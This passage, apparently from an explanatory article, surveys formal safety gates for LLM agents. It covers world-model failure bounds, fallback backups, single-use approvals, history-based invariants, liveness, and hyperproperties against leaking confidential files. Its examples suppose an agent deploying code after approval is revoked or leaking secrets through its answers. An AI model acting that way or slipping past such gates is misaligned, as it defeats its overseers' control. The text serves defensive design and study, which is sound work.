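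The range itself may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model fails with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe relative to the model stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this guarantees about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. They therefore suggest monitoring whether the world behaves as the model predicts, switching to a trustworthy backup if it doesn't, and limiting how long a system may run before it needs verifying again. In their view, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

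Sometimes the missing information belongs to another service that can cooperate. In Santos-Grueiro's system, an approval service can issue a single-use permission that expires. The service that makes the change uses up this permission in the same step, so the approval can't disappear between the check and the action.

### Harms that a single state does not show

An invariant applies to one state at a time, but some rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an agent may deploy code only while the owner's approval is valid. If the agent deploys the code and the owner revokes the approval, in either order, the final state contains deployed code without a valid approval. The agent has broken the rule only if it deployed after the revocation.

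The remedy is to make the history part of the state. If the database stores the time of each event, a gate can check "no deployment after revocation". Peng and Wu's budget rule adds up a team's spending over the past 24 hours. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* includes a similar rule that limits how many security flaw reports one software maintainer can receive within a set period.

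Other rules require something good to happen. A gate that blocks every purchase keeps spending within the budget, but the company may run out of supplies. In physical systems, blocking actions can itself be dangerous, as when a gate blocks every steering command in a moving car. This is another reason Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The invariant must then also exclude any state from which the backup could no longer reach safety.

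Some rules can't be checked even with the complete history of a run. One such rule is that an agent's public answers must not reveal anything about a confidential file. Each answer may look harmless, and finding a leak requires comparing the answers with those the agent would have given if the file had been different. Dalrymple and colleagues allow safety specifications to include hyperproperties, which are conditions that compare several possible runs.

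A system's design can guarantee some of these conditions without a gate. In Agentic Redux, each agent receives only the data it needs. The paper proves that if two states differ only in data hidden from an agent, the agent makes the same proposal in both, given the same responses from its language model and tools. An agent that never receives the confidential file, directly or through its tools, can't reveal its contents.
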